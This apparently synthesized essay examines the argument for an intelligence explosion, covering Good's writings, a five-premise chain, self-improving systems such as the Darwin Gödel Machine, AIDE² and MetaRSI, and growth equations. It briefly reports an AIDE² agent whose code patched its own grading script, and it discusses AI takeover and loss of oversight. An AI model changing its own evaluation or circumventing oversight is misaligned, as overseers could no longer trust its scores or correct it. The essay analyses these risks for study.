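# Artificial general intelligence that can rewrite its own code and is indifferent to people: the case for government attention and the objections

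## The argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people do, about as well as people do them. A long-standing argument about its dangers starts from the fact that designing AI is one of those tasks. An AGI could therefore work on better AI, perhaps by rewriting its own software, and the result could be a system far more capable than any person. If that system's goals gave no weight to human welfare, it could destroy humanity or push it aside while pursuing them. People who accept the argument conclude that governments should attend to the danger before such a system exists, but critics dispute nearly every step.

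### Terms

An AGI could do an accountant's job this month and a patent lawyer's the next, learning each about as well as a capable recruit would. A chess program is not an AGI, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is a further stage, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual domain. It would outperform people in physics, military planning, programming and persuasion by about as much as chess programs already outperform every human player at chess.

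Modern AI consists only partly of source code, the instructions that programmers write. Developers write source code to train an AI model, but the training then sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that hold most of what it has learned. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A scaffold of ordinary software around the model gives it tools, memory and instructions, for example by letting it search the web and keep notes between sessions. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an "AI model" and an "AI system", which combines models with other components. An AI that "rewrites its own code" might be changing its training code, its weights or its scaffold, and these differ greatly in how hard they are to improve.

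Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improvement making AI better at finding the next. For example, an AI might find a better way to train models, and a successor trained that way might find a still better one. An AI that made its own software run 10 percent faster without becoming any better at finding further speedups would have improved itself, but not recursively. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement fast enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less.

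An AI is indifferent to people if its goals give no weight to human welfare. Such a system could harm people while pursuing its goals, just as a construction firm that drains a marsh to build a road harms the frogs without any hostility toward them. The argument therefore does not depend on machines coming to hate people.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument's best-known early author is Irving John Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Turing had already said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Good proposed a mechanism by which this could happen.

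Good (1959) made the argument on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture he gave at IBM. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. At that point an "explosion" would occur, machines would take over the problems of science, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He also expected very little warning, because he thought no artificial brain would be much use until it was close to the critical size. The world would therefore pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

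Three years later, Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that such machines could offer useful political advice if they were properly "motivated". He added that sooner or later there should be only one of them, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

The famous statement of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how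 to keep it under control".

Many readers know the passage without the condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the quotation just before it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat notes that the clause is often left out and admits that he had long counted Good among the optimists. The 1965 paper gives some grounds for that reading. Good opens it by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and in the concluding section he repeats the line about the last invention without the condition. But he also puts the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, warns that the "sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative, and mentions the possibility that the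 human race will become redundant. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

His dates were badly wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he predicted it for 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before the end of the century. These errors do not affect the logic of the argument, but they are a fair reason to distrust anyone's confidence about when such a machine will arrive.

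### The five premises

Spelled out in full, the modern argument has five premises.

1. A general AI could improve the software and training that produce AI.
2. The gains would compound until AI is superintelligent.
3. Superintelligent AI would outperform people in the domains on which power depends.
4. Unless its developers make it otherwise, such an AI may be indifferent to people, and indifference is enough for catastrophe.
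5. Developers and markets will not guard against this sufficiently, and governments must start before the danger is plain.

Premise 1 follows almost entirely from Good's definition of his machine. It surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, including machine design, so it can design better machines. The modern argument starts with an AI about as good as people, and for that AI premise 1 is a factual claim that could be false. Good guessed that if a machine of ordinary human intellect were possible, it was "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent one could be built at double the cost. On compounding, he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur but gave no argument. He had been more careful in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he bet against it.

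Premise 4 restates his 1959 point about the aim given to the machines. Because it uses the word "may", its defenders need to show only that a superintelligent AI's indifference is a real possibility and that nothing rules it out by default. Premise 5, by contrast, concerns companies and states, and it combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. Developers might neglect the danger while governments still had good reason to wait for clearer evidence.

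Some policy documents make premise 1 true by definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* is a submission to the United Nations that Jerome Glenn wrote for the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. It lists among the abilities of an AGI that it can "re-write or edit its code to be more intelligent", and do so continually, so that it improves faster and faster. On this definition, a system that could do every intellectual job a person can, but could not alter itself, would not be an AGI. The definition therefore assumes that a general AI could improve AI, which should be settled by examining actual machines. It also assumes part of premise 2, although Glenn leaves open whether superintelligence would follow almost immediately, after some years or never. A treaty that adopted this wording might not cover an AI that designed a more capable successor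 without changing its own code.

Other definitions are based on ability and leave the question open. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises several of them, including that of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who says AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and score AI systems on ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57 percent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. They list "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, as a separate entry, and note that the types of AI on their list can arrive before or after AGI. The separation is useful because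 most well-educated adults could not do the work of a leading AI laboratory, so a system could score 100 percent without settling premise 1. A narrower system could also satisfy premise 1 while scoring well below 100 percent.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument can end in either a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that governments should study and monitor the risk, for instance by paying for a team that tests new models and reports to ministers. The strong one is that governments should make the risk one of their top priorities and act on it with binding rules or treaties, putting in the political effort those take.

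Suppose someone thinks premise 1 is 80 percent likely, premise 2 is 80 percent likely if premise 1 is true, and so on down the list, each premise at 80 percent given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33 percent. A person who finds every single step convincing should still think it more likely than not that the argument fails somewhere. At 60 percent for each premise the product drops to 8 percent, and at 40 percent to 1 percent. To reach even odds, each premise needs about 87 percent.

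How much certainty is enough depends on what the conclusion would cost. Preparation is worth paying for when

*p* × *b* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the argument holds, *b* is the benefit that preparation would bring if it does, and *c* is the cost. Take a monitoring office that costs $100 million a year. For someone who gives each premise only 40 percent, so that *p* is 1 percent, the office is worth having if its work would bring benefits of more than $10 billion a year in the case where the danger is real. That is a low bar when the possible loss is everyone's life. Monitoring also produces evidence about the premises themselves, which has value even if they turn out to be false. A programme of rules and treaties that costs $100 billion a year has to clear a bar a thousand times higher at the same *p*. It must also be the right programme, since rules written too early may be aimed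 at the wrong systems, and it must be a better use of attention than work on pandemics or nuclear war. The strong conclusion can survive odds well below one half. It cannot survive on small odds alone in the way the weak one can.

Good had seen the case for the weak conclusion by 1970. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to consider them. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

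Multiplying the 80 percent figures works only if each one is conditional on the earlier claims being true. The claim that AI will outdo people in every field that confers power may look unlikely by itself, but it is close to certain for someone who has already granted superintelligence. Anyone who multiplies the unconditional figures will get a product that is too low.

The 33 percent is the chance that one particular chain of reasoning holds. Reading it as the chance of the harm is a more serious mistake, because the same harm can come about in other ways. Even if premise 1 is false, human researchers could still build a superintelligence by ordinary work, and premises 3 to 5 would then apply as before. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight,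 from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing so. Passive loss of control is another route to the harm, and it requires neither rewritten code nor an intelligence explosion. If the five-premise route had a 33 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and all other routes together had an independent 20 percent chance, the total would be 1 − (0.67 × 0.80), or about 46 percent.

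The extra routes deserve the same scrutiny as the first, and only those that end in a loss people could not reverse belong in the sum. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. It adds that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. For example, a firm that can no longer understand its own pricing software has lost some control but can still switch the software off.

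## What it means for an AI to rewrite its own code

Premise 1 is that a general AI could improve the software and training that produce AI. Early writers mostly pictured a single program that reads its own source code, improves part of it, and runs the new version. Modern AI systems do not work this way, so it matters which kind of change the premise is about.

### A program that edits its own source

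Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, described an AI that can rewrite its own code in 2001 and 2007, calling it a "seed AI". Its programmers would write only the seed, which could start well below human ability in most fields as long as it could understand and change its own design. For example, a seed that spends half its time searching stored facts could rewrite its search routine to run ten times faster, then use the time saved to look for the next improvement. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), Yudkowsky counted self-improvement as recursive only if it expanded the system's capacity to improve.

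Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, gave the idea its strictest form in the Gödel machine, set out in a 2007 paper. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine works like this:

1. A solver works on whatever task the designers have set, and a utility function puts a number on how well things go over the machine's lifetime.
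2. A proof searcher runs alongside the solver. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the machine's entire code, including the proof searcher.
3. The searcher works through possible proofs, looking for one which shows that a particular rewrite is worth making now.
4. If it finds one, the machine installs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code.

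The theorem in step 3 has the form

E[*u* | install the rewrite now] > E[*u* | keep the present code and go on searching],

where E[*u*] is expected utility. The right-hand side already counts any better rewrites that the machine might find by waiting, so a small gain that would block a larger one fails the test. The same theorem covers a better solver, a better proof searcher, and a better method of improving proof searchers. The machine therefore needs no separate layer for improving its own improver.

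People who build working systems have given up on proving that a change to an AI's code will improve it, because such proofs are seldom available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software by itself. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a tool for running tests, may help the agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. The effect depends on the underlying model's training and on the task, and nobody has axioms from which to derive it.

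Proof works when someone can state the goal exactly. A machine could prove that a new sorting routine always returns the same list as the old one in fewer steps. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that no procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement, but proofs about particular rewrites are still possible. A lack of mathematical skill is no longer the main obstacle. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. But a prover still needs a precise statement, and "this version will be a better AI researcher" is not precise enough.

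### Four ways to change a modern AI

In the seed AI picture, a program's ability lies in code that somebody wrote and that a clever reader could improve. A modern model's ability lies mostly in its weights, which were not written by hand. The short code that runs the weights reveals almost nothing about why the model can translate French, and a model that opened its own weights file would find billions of unlabelled numbers.

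Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a system probably needs an adequate description of its own workings before it can improve itself fully and without help. They find no evidence that current models have one, and they regard this as a serious barrier. The argument is hard to apply to premise 1 because human engineers don't have such a description of the models either. They have still built much better models by changing the training recipe, training a model, measuring the result and keeping what works. An AI could do the same without understanding its own weights, so the barrier is a much stronger objection to a seed AI than to an AI that does an engineer's job.

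An AI in that job could change AI in four ways. The quickest is to edit the scaffold, which many recent papers call the "harness" and which includes the model's instructions, tools, memory, and strategy for searching through possible solutions. An edit takes effect immediately and needs no training, so most of the work is in testing whether it helped. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that added instructions also require extra computation, because the model has to process them again every time someone uses it. A scaffold can only draw on abilities the model already has.

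Retraining the weights is a deeper change than editing the scaffold. Developers usually train an existing model further on new examples, which can take hours or days on specialised chips even for a small model. The new skill then takes no extra computation to use and remains if the scaffold changes. But each round of training can damage skills the model already had, and it is hard to trace a gain to any one change.

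Improving the training code doesn't change existing models, only those later trained with it. Writing the change may take minutes, but testing it requires trial training runs, and a gain in a small trial can disappear at full size. Even so, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade, and they credit many small changes more than a few breakthroughs. Small changes that can be tested one at a time are well suited to automated search.

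Designing a successor takes longer than the other ways an AI could rewrite itself, but it could improve more things, because the model's size, internal structure, data and training method can all change at once. For a leading model, this takes months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Successors have tended to cost far more than their predecessors, because the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade.

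### What working systems have changed

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with trial and error. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit software.

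The run took about two weeks. The success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents made changes that a human engineer might have made. They learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and let a model choose the best. The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench problems with the evolved scaffold and 19 percent with the original.

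The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive never changed. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests. They also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Its progress soon tapered off, which is decent evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

The evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine is not conclusive, because the system judges an agent's ability to improve itself by its coding score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a follow-up, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), reports that this work found that an agent's current score can differ from how productive its descendants turn out to be.

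AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs other than its own. A language model proposes variations on a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the next round builds on the better ones. People supply the problem and the evaluator, and the evaluator stays fixed. Liu and colleagues therefore class AlphaEvolve as a system that changes only its outputs. But those outputs include faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips, and training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices on chips. AlphaEvolve can thus help make the next generation of AI cheaper without changing its own code.

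A 2026 system called AIDE² comes closer to premise 1 because its tests are AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, and a fixed rule keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent then earns a better grade on the same budget (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the rule accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that engineers at the same company, Weco AI, had developed over two years.

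The main run kept both underlying models and the outer agent fixed, so it never put an improved agent in charge of making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tried that separately. They gave the outer role to an agent from the middle of the run and compared it with the human-designed one, using three runs for each. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference.

In AIDE², the researchers chose the tasks and the grading, but the final agent's code altered how its own work was graded. One task's scoring script had a fault that made it fail on every case if any single case failed, and the agent's code included a patch that prevented this. The patch was harmless and even helpful, but a less benign one could have raised the agent's grade without improving its ability.

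The roadmap's main point is that a better agent is not necessarily a better improver. Liu and colleagues define the improver as whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. They say researchers should test whether it has improved by giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then comparing what each produces. Among the systems they review, Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI-v1 has the strongest result of this kind.

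MetaRSI-v1 can create training data from a model's attempts at tasks, edit the model's scaffold and retrain its weights. A scheduling agent chooses the order of these operations and can rewrite the instructions for each. Another agent revises the scheduler after each round. A single model, the openly available Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, performs all of these roles, and the only outside check is an automatic test of whether an answer is right. One round raised the model's average score on four tests of coding, science and mathematics by 10.9 points. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, rose from 10.3 to 19.5 percent.

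Tan and colleagues then ran the second round twice from the same starting point. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised improver added 7.2. Over five rounds, the original added 20.7 points in total and the revised one added 26.2. The revision therefore made the improver better, at least in this setting. The advantage was somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted the resources used to revise the improver separately from the matched budgets. The gains also shrank every round, and even the revised improver added only 1.4 points in the fifth.

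Much of MetaRSI-v1 stayed fixed. The researchers chose the tests, and no part of the system could edit the scoring, the rule for releasing a new version, or the topmost agent. Each retraining started from the same base model and adjusted a small add-on to it. Tan and colleagues call the system an amplifier because it brings out and rearranges abilities the model already has. They argue that new knowledge must come from outside, such as from a document, an experiment or a human expert.

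In a survey of 45 recent self-improvement systems, 69 percent relied on tests that a machine can easily mark. The field's successes therefore come mostly from the part of AI research where a right answer is easy to recognise. These systems provide little evidence about whether an AI can choose which research direction deserves a year of work, which is a different sort of problem.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's scale, which distinguishes mere self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed framework, and "strong" recursive self-improvement. In the strong form, a system gets better at improving itself, which starts a loop with no obvious limit. The three judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached this form. MetaRSI-v1 partly fits it, since its improver got better, but within a framework that people had fixed and with diminishing returns.

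### Hard cases

A program can literally rewrite itself without any recursive self-improvement. Many compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run, can compile themselves. Suppose programmers change one so that it produces faster code. They compile the new source with the old version, then compile the same source again with the result. The second copy runs faster than the first. A third pass produces the same program as the second, because the compiler only applies an improvement that people found and has no means of finding another.

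Agents that edit their own prompts are harder to classify, and much depends on whether the changes last beyond the current task. *AREX* (2026) presents a "recursively self-improving" research agent, but the loop it describes only improves an answer. The agent checks a draft and revises it until its confidence passes a threshold. An agent that kept a better prompt for later tasks would have improved itself in a modest way. Promptbreeder, another system in the roadmap, goes further by also evolving the prompts that tell it how to change its prompts.

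*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this last feature a requirement. Under its definition, a system must revise the rule it uses to make changes, then use the revised rule to make later ones. Promptbreeder's evolving instructions are a small example. A model that trains on its own outputs usually doesn't meet the requirement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains that in many such systems, the model improves each round and produces better data for the next, but the method for producing and filtering that data stays the same.

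The strict definition helps sort research systems, but it is a poor guide to danger. A fixed procedure that reliably turned each model into a much better one could still produce superintelligence. The argument depends on whether each generation is better than the last at making its successor, which can happen under an unchanged procedure if the better model carries it out better.

In a laboratory where a model writes most of the code, human researchers are still part of the system that improves the AI if they choose the experiments and decide which results to trust. AI is improving AI there, but the share of code it writes is a bad measure of how much, because typing may never have been what held the researchers back. The process still becomes recursive if each new model makes them noticeably faster at building the next one, even though no program edits itself.

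Finally, a company of AI agents could do all of this without people. Some agents would write training code, others would clean data or run experiments, and together they would train a model better than any of them. No agent would change its own code or weights, and the agents might keep running unaltered alongside their successor. Glenn's wording would exclude this company because it requires an AGI to edit its own code, even though the company does just what Good described in 1965.

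### Whether the argument needs self-rewriting

Recursive improvement requires only AI that builds better AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. Developers might scale up existing methods or find a new paradigm, superintelligence might emerge from a large collective of agents, or AI might improve AI recursively. They define recursive improvement broadly, to include AI that speeds up AI research, and AI that selects or creates better training data for the next model, which they think is plausibly happening already.

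AI can therefore become more capable through code, data or cooperation, but only improvement through code resembles a program rewriting itself. Better data can produce a better successor with the training code unchanged. A collective can become more capable by adding members or dividing the work better, even if every member stays the same. That gain becomes recursive only if the collective uses its added ability to improve AI, for instance by designing a successor or a better way to organise itself.

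Literal self-rewriting still matters because it could be faster than training a new model and harder for outsiders to notice. A scaffold edit can be written and tested in hours, while a new leading model takes months, so each generation of an intelligence explosion that relied on full training runs would take much longer unless AI shortened those runs too. Training a leading model also occupies a large data centre for a long time, whereas an agent could edit its scaffold on hardware already running for another purpose. Finally, a successor with new weights might not share its maker's goals, so an AI that cares about its goals has a reason for caution that might not apply to a small edit to its tools.

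Read broadly, premise 1 requires only that an AI can do what human researchers already do, with the same access to chips and data. The first AGI might not be a good enough researcher, since matching a well-educated adult does not guarantee that skill. Using tests that people chose, existing AI systems have found real improvements to scaffolds and training data, and have improved models through small adjustments to their weights, but none has trained a new leading model from scratch.

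## Whether the improvements would compound

Premise 2 is that the gains from AI improving AI would build on one another until AI is superintelligent, which I. J. Good thought was obvious. But a process can improve itself in every round and still stall, because each gain can be smaller than the last. MetaRSI-v1 seemed to be stalling when its gains shrank over five rounds. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out what determines whether gains compound or shrink.

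### Chalmers's argument

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a chain of premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the title word as another name for the intelligence explosion, and argues in three steps:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
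3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so the argument doesn't need an overnight explosion. Every step also carries the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest.

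The second step depends on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is a good candidate, because whoever trains a human-level AI can then improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent.

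In the third step, the improvements compound. Suppose the first AI to surpass human intelligence is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers. It should also be better than them at making AI, so it can build a system 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and that system can do the same. At that rate, 49 generations are enough to reach 100 times human intelligence, the figure Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence.

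The argument that improvements would compound works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He also considers a case where the thesis fails and each gain is half the previous one, so that a 10 percent gain leads to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total improvement would then never exceed about 21 percent, however many generations followed.

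Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, but his answer to them is short. He points out that Alan Turing's design ability was only a fairly small step above an average person's, yet it allowed him to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are fair, so the Turing example is weak evidence against diminishing returns.

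Chalmers notes, though, that the proportionality thesis needs to hold only for one type of system and for a limited number of generations. It could also be about an ability other than intelligence, such as programming, as long as having more of that ability makes a system correspondingly better at building systems that have more of it. Whether other abilities would rise along with programming is a separate question.

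### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way of putting numbers on the proportionality thesis. They write

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*,

where *A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. When *A* doubles, the speed of progress goes up by a factor of 2^*r*.

If *r* is exactly 1, the speed doubles whenever capability does, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

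Suppose *k* is 1 per year and *A* starts at 1. The equation then gives these times:

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.74 years | 0.69 years | 0.65 years |
| Second doubling | 0.85 years | 0.69 years | 0.56 years |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 15 years | 6.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Time to reach 1,000,000 | 74 years | 13.8 years | 4.7 years |
| Curve becomes vertical | never | never | 5 years |

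The three cases look much alike at first. After one year, *A* is about 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1, and ordinary error in measuring AI capability could easily hide the difference. An exponent below 1 rules out an explosion, but growth still continues without limit when *r* is 0.8. AI could improve a thousandfold in 15 years at that rate, so premise 2 might come true slowly.

The value of *r* depends on two things that economists already study. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains the connection using a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the model is

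d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 62 percent. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The larger β is, the more work each further percentage gain takes.

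Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*, and let *A* be the efficiency of the software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the model gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = (δ × *C*^λ) × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

This is the growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises research output by 62 percent, but harder problems cut the growth that this output yields by 29 percent, so the growth rate rises by 15 percent.

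In this derivation, *A* measures how efficiently AI runs, and a rising *A* means more copies of the same worker, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at everything, especially tasks with no clean test for the answer. An *r* above 1 would therefore produce a rapidly growing AI workforce, but concluding that this would lead to superintelligence requires a further assumption.

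### Estimates of the returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to measure these returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that AI can do all AI research and the stock of chips stops growing. Their toy example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the next doublings take 3 and then 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and 1.1 months, and on this pattern efficiency grows without limit as the eighth month ends. If they take 6 and then 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

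Eth and Davidson also use the letter *r*, but they define it differently. Theirs is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. To keep the two apart, call it *s*. If *R* is the research done so far, then *A* = *R*^*s*. Once AI does the research, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and without duplicated effort it follows that

*r* = 2 − 1/*s*.

For both numbers, progress accelerates above 1 and slows below it, but their values match only at 1. An *s* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of 0, an *s* of 2 to an *r* of 1.5, and an *s* of 4 to an *r* of 1.75. Anyone who puts an *s* of 4 into the growth equation in place of *r* will predict a far faster explosion than the evidence supports.

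The evidence comes from past progress in software. In image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated *s* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought argues that such figures leave out the extra gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning, as well as abilities that are new rather than just more efficient. Because of either omission, the true value might be twice as high. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which Eth and Davidson lower to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power was also growing when the historical gains were made.

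The final range includes 1, so the data don't settle whether progress would accelerate. Several of the adjustments are also rough judgements as large as the quantity in dispute. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely", which is about as strong a conclusion as the figures support. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvement could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips.

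Progress that slows down can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *s* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings produce a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. If *s* is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

AI could improve more than software, so *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and just 5 percent automation in other sectors made the growth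 curve vertical within six years.

In a review of the field, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one unless machines also took over production. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* warns against relying too heavily on the research model that all these estimates share. Studies of individual products show improvements getting harder, but firms may respond by switching to new products with plenty of room for improvement. If AI researchers can switch techniques in the same way, measuring one at a time will overstate β.

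### Faster than exponential without going vertical

In the standard equation, growth that outpaces every exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula. An alternative is d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*, which could hold if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew. *A* would then outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every date. Starting from 10, it would pass 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three.

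In a continuous model, very few formulas produce a vertical curve, one that reaches infinity in a finite time. But AI improves in steps, because a system has to exist before it can help to build the next one. A finite number of finite steps adds up to a finite gain, however large each step is. The curve can therefore become vertical only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, so the generation time (how long one round of improvement takes) must shrink towards zero.

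The time each generation takes must also shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit and the curve never becomes vertical, even if each generation brings an astronomical gain. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and a modest fixed gain in each is enough to make the curve vertical.

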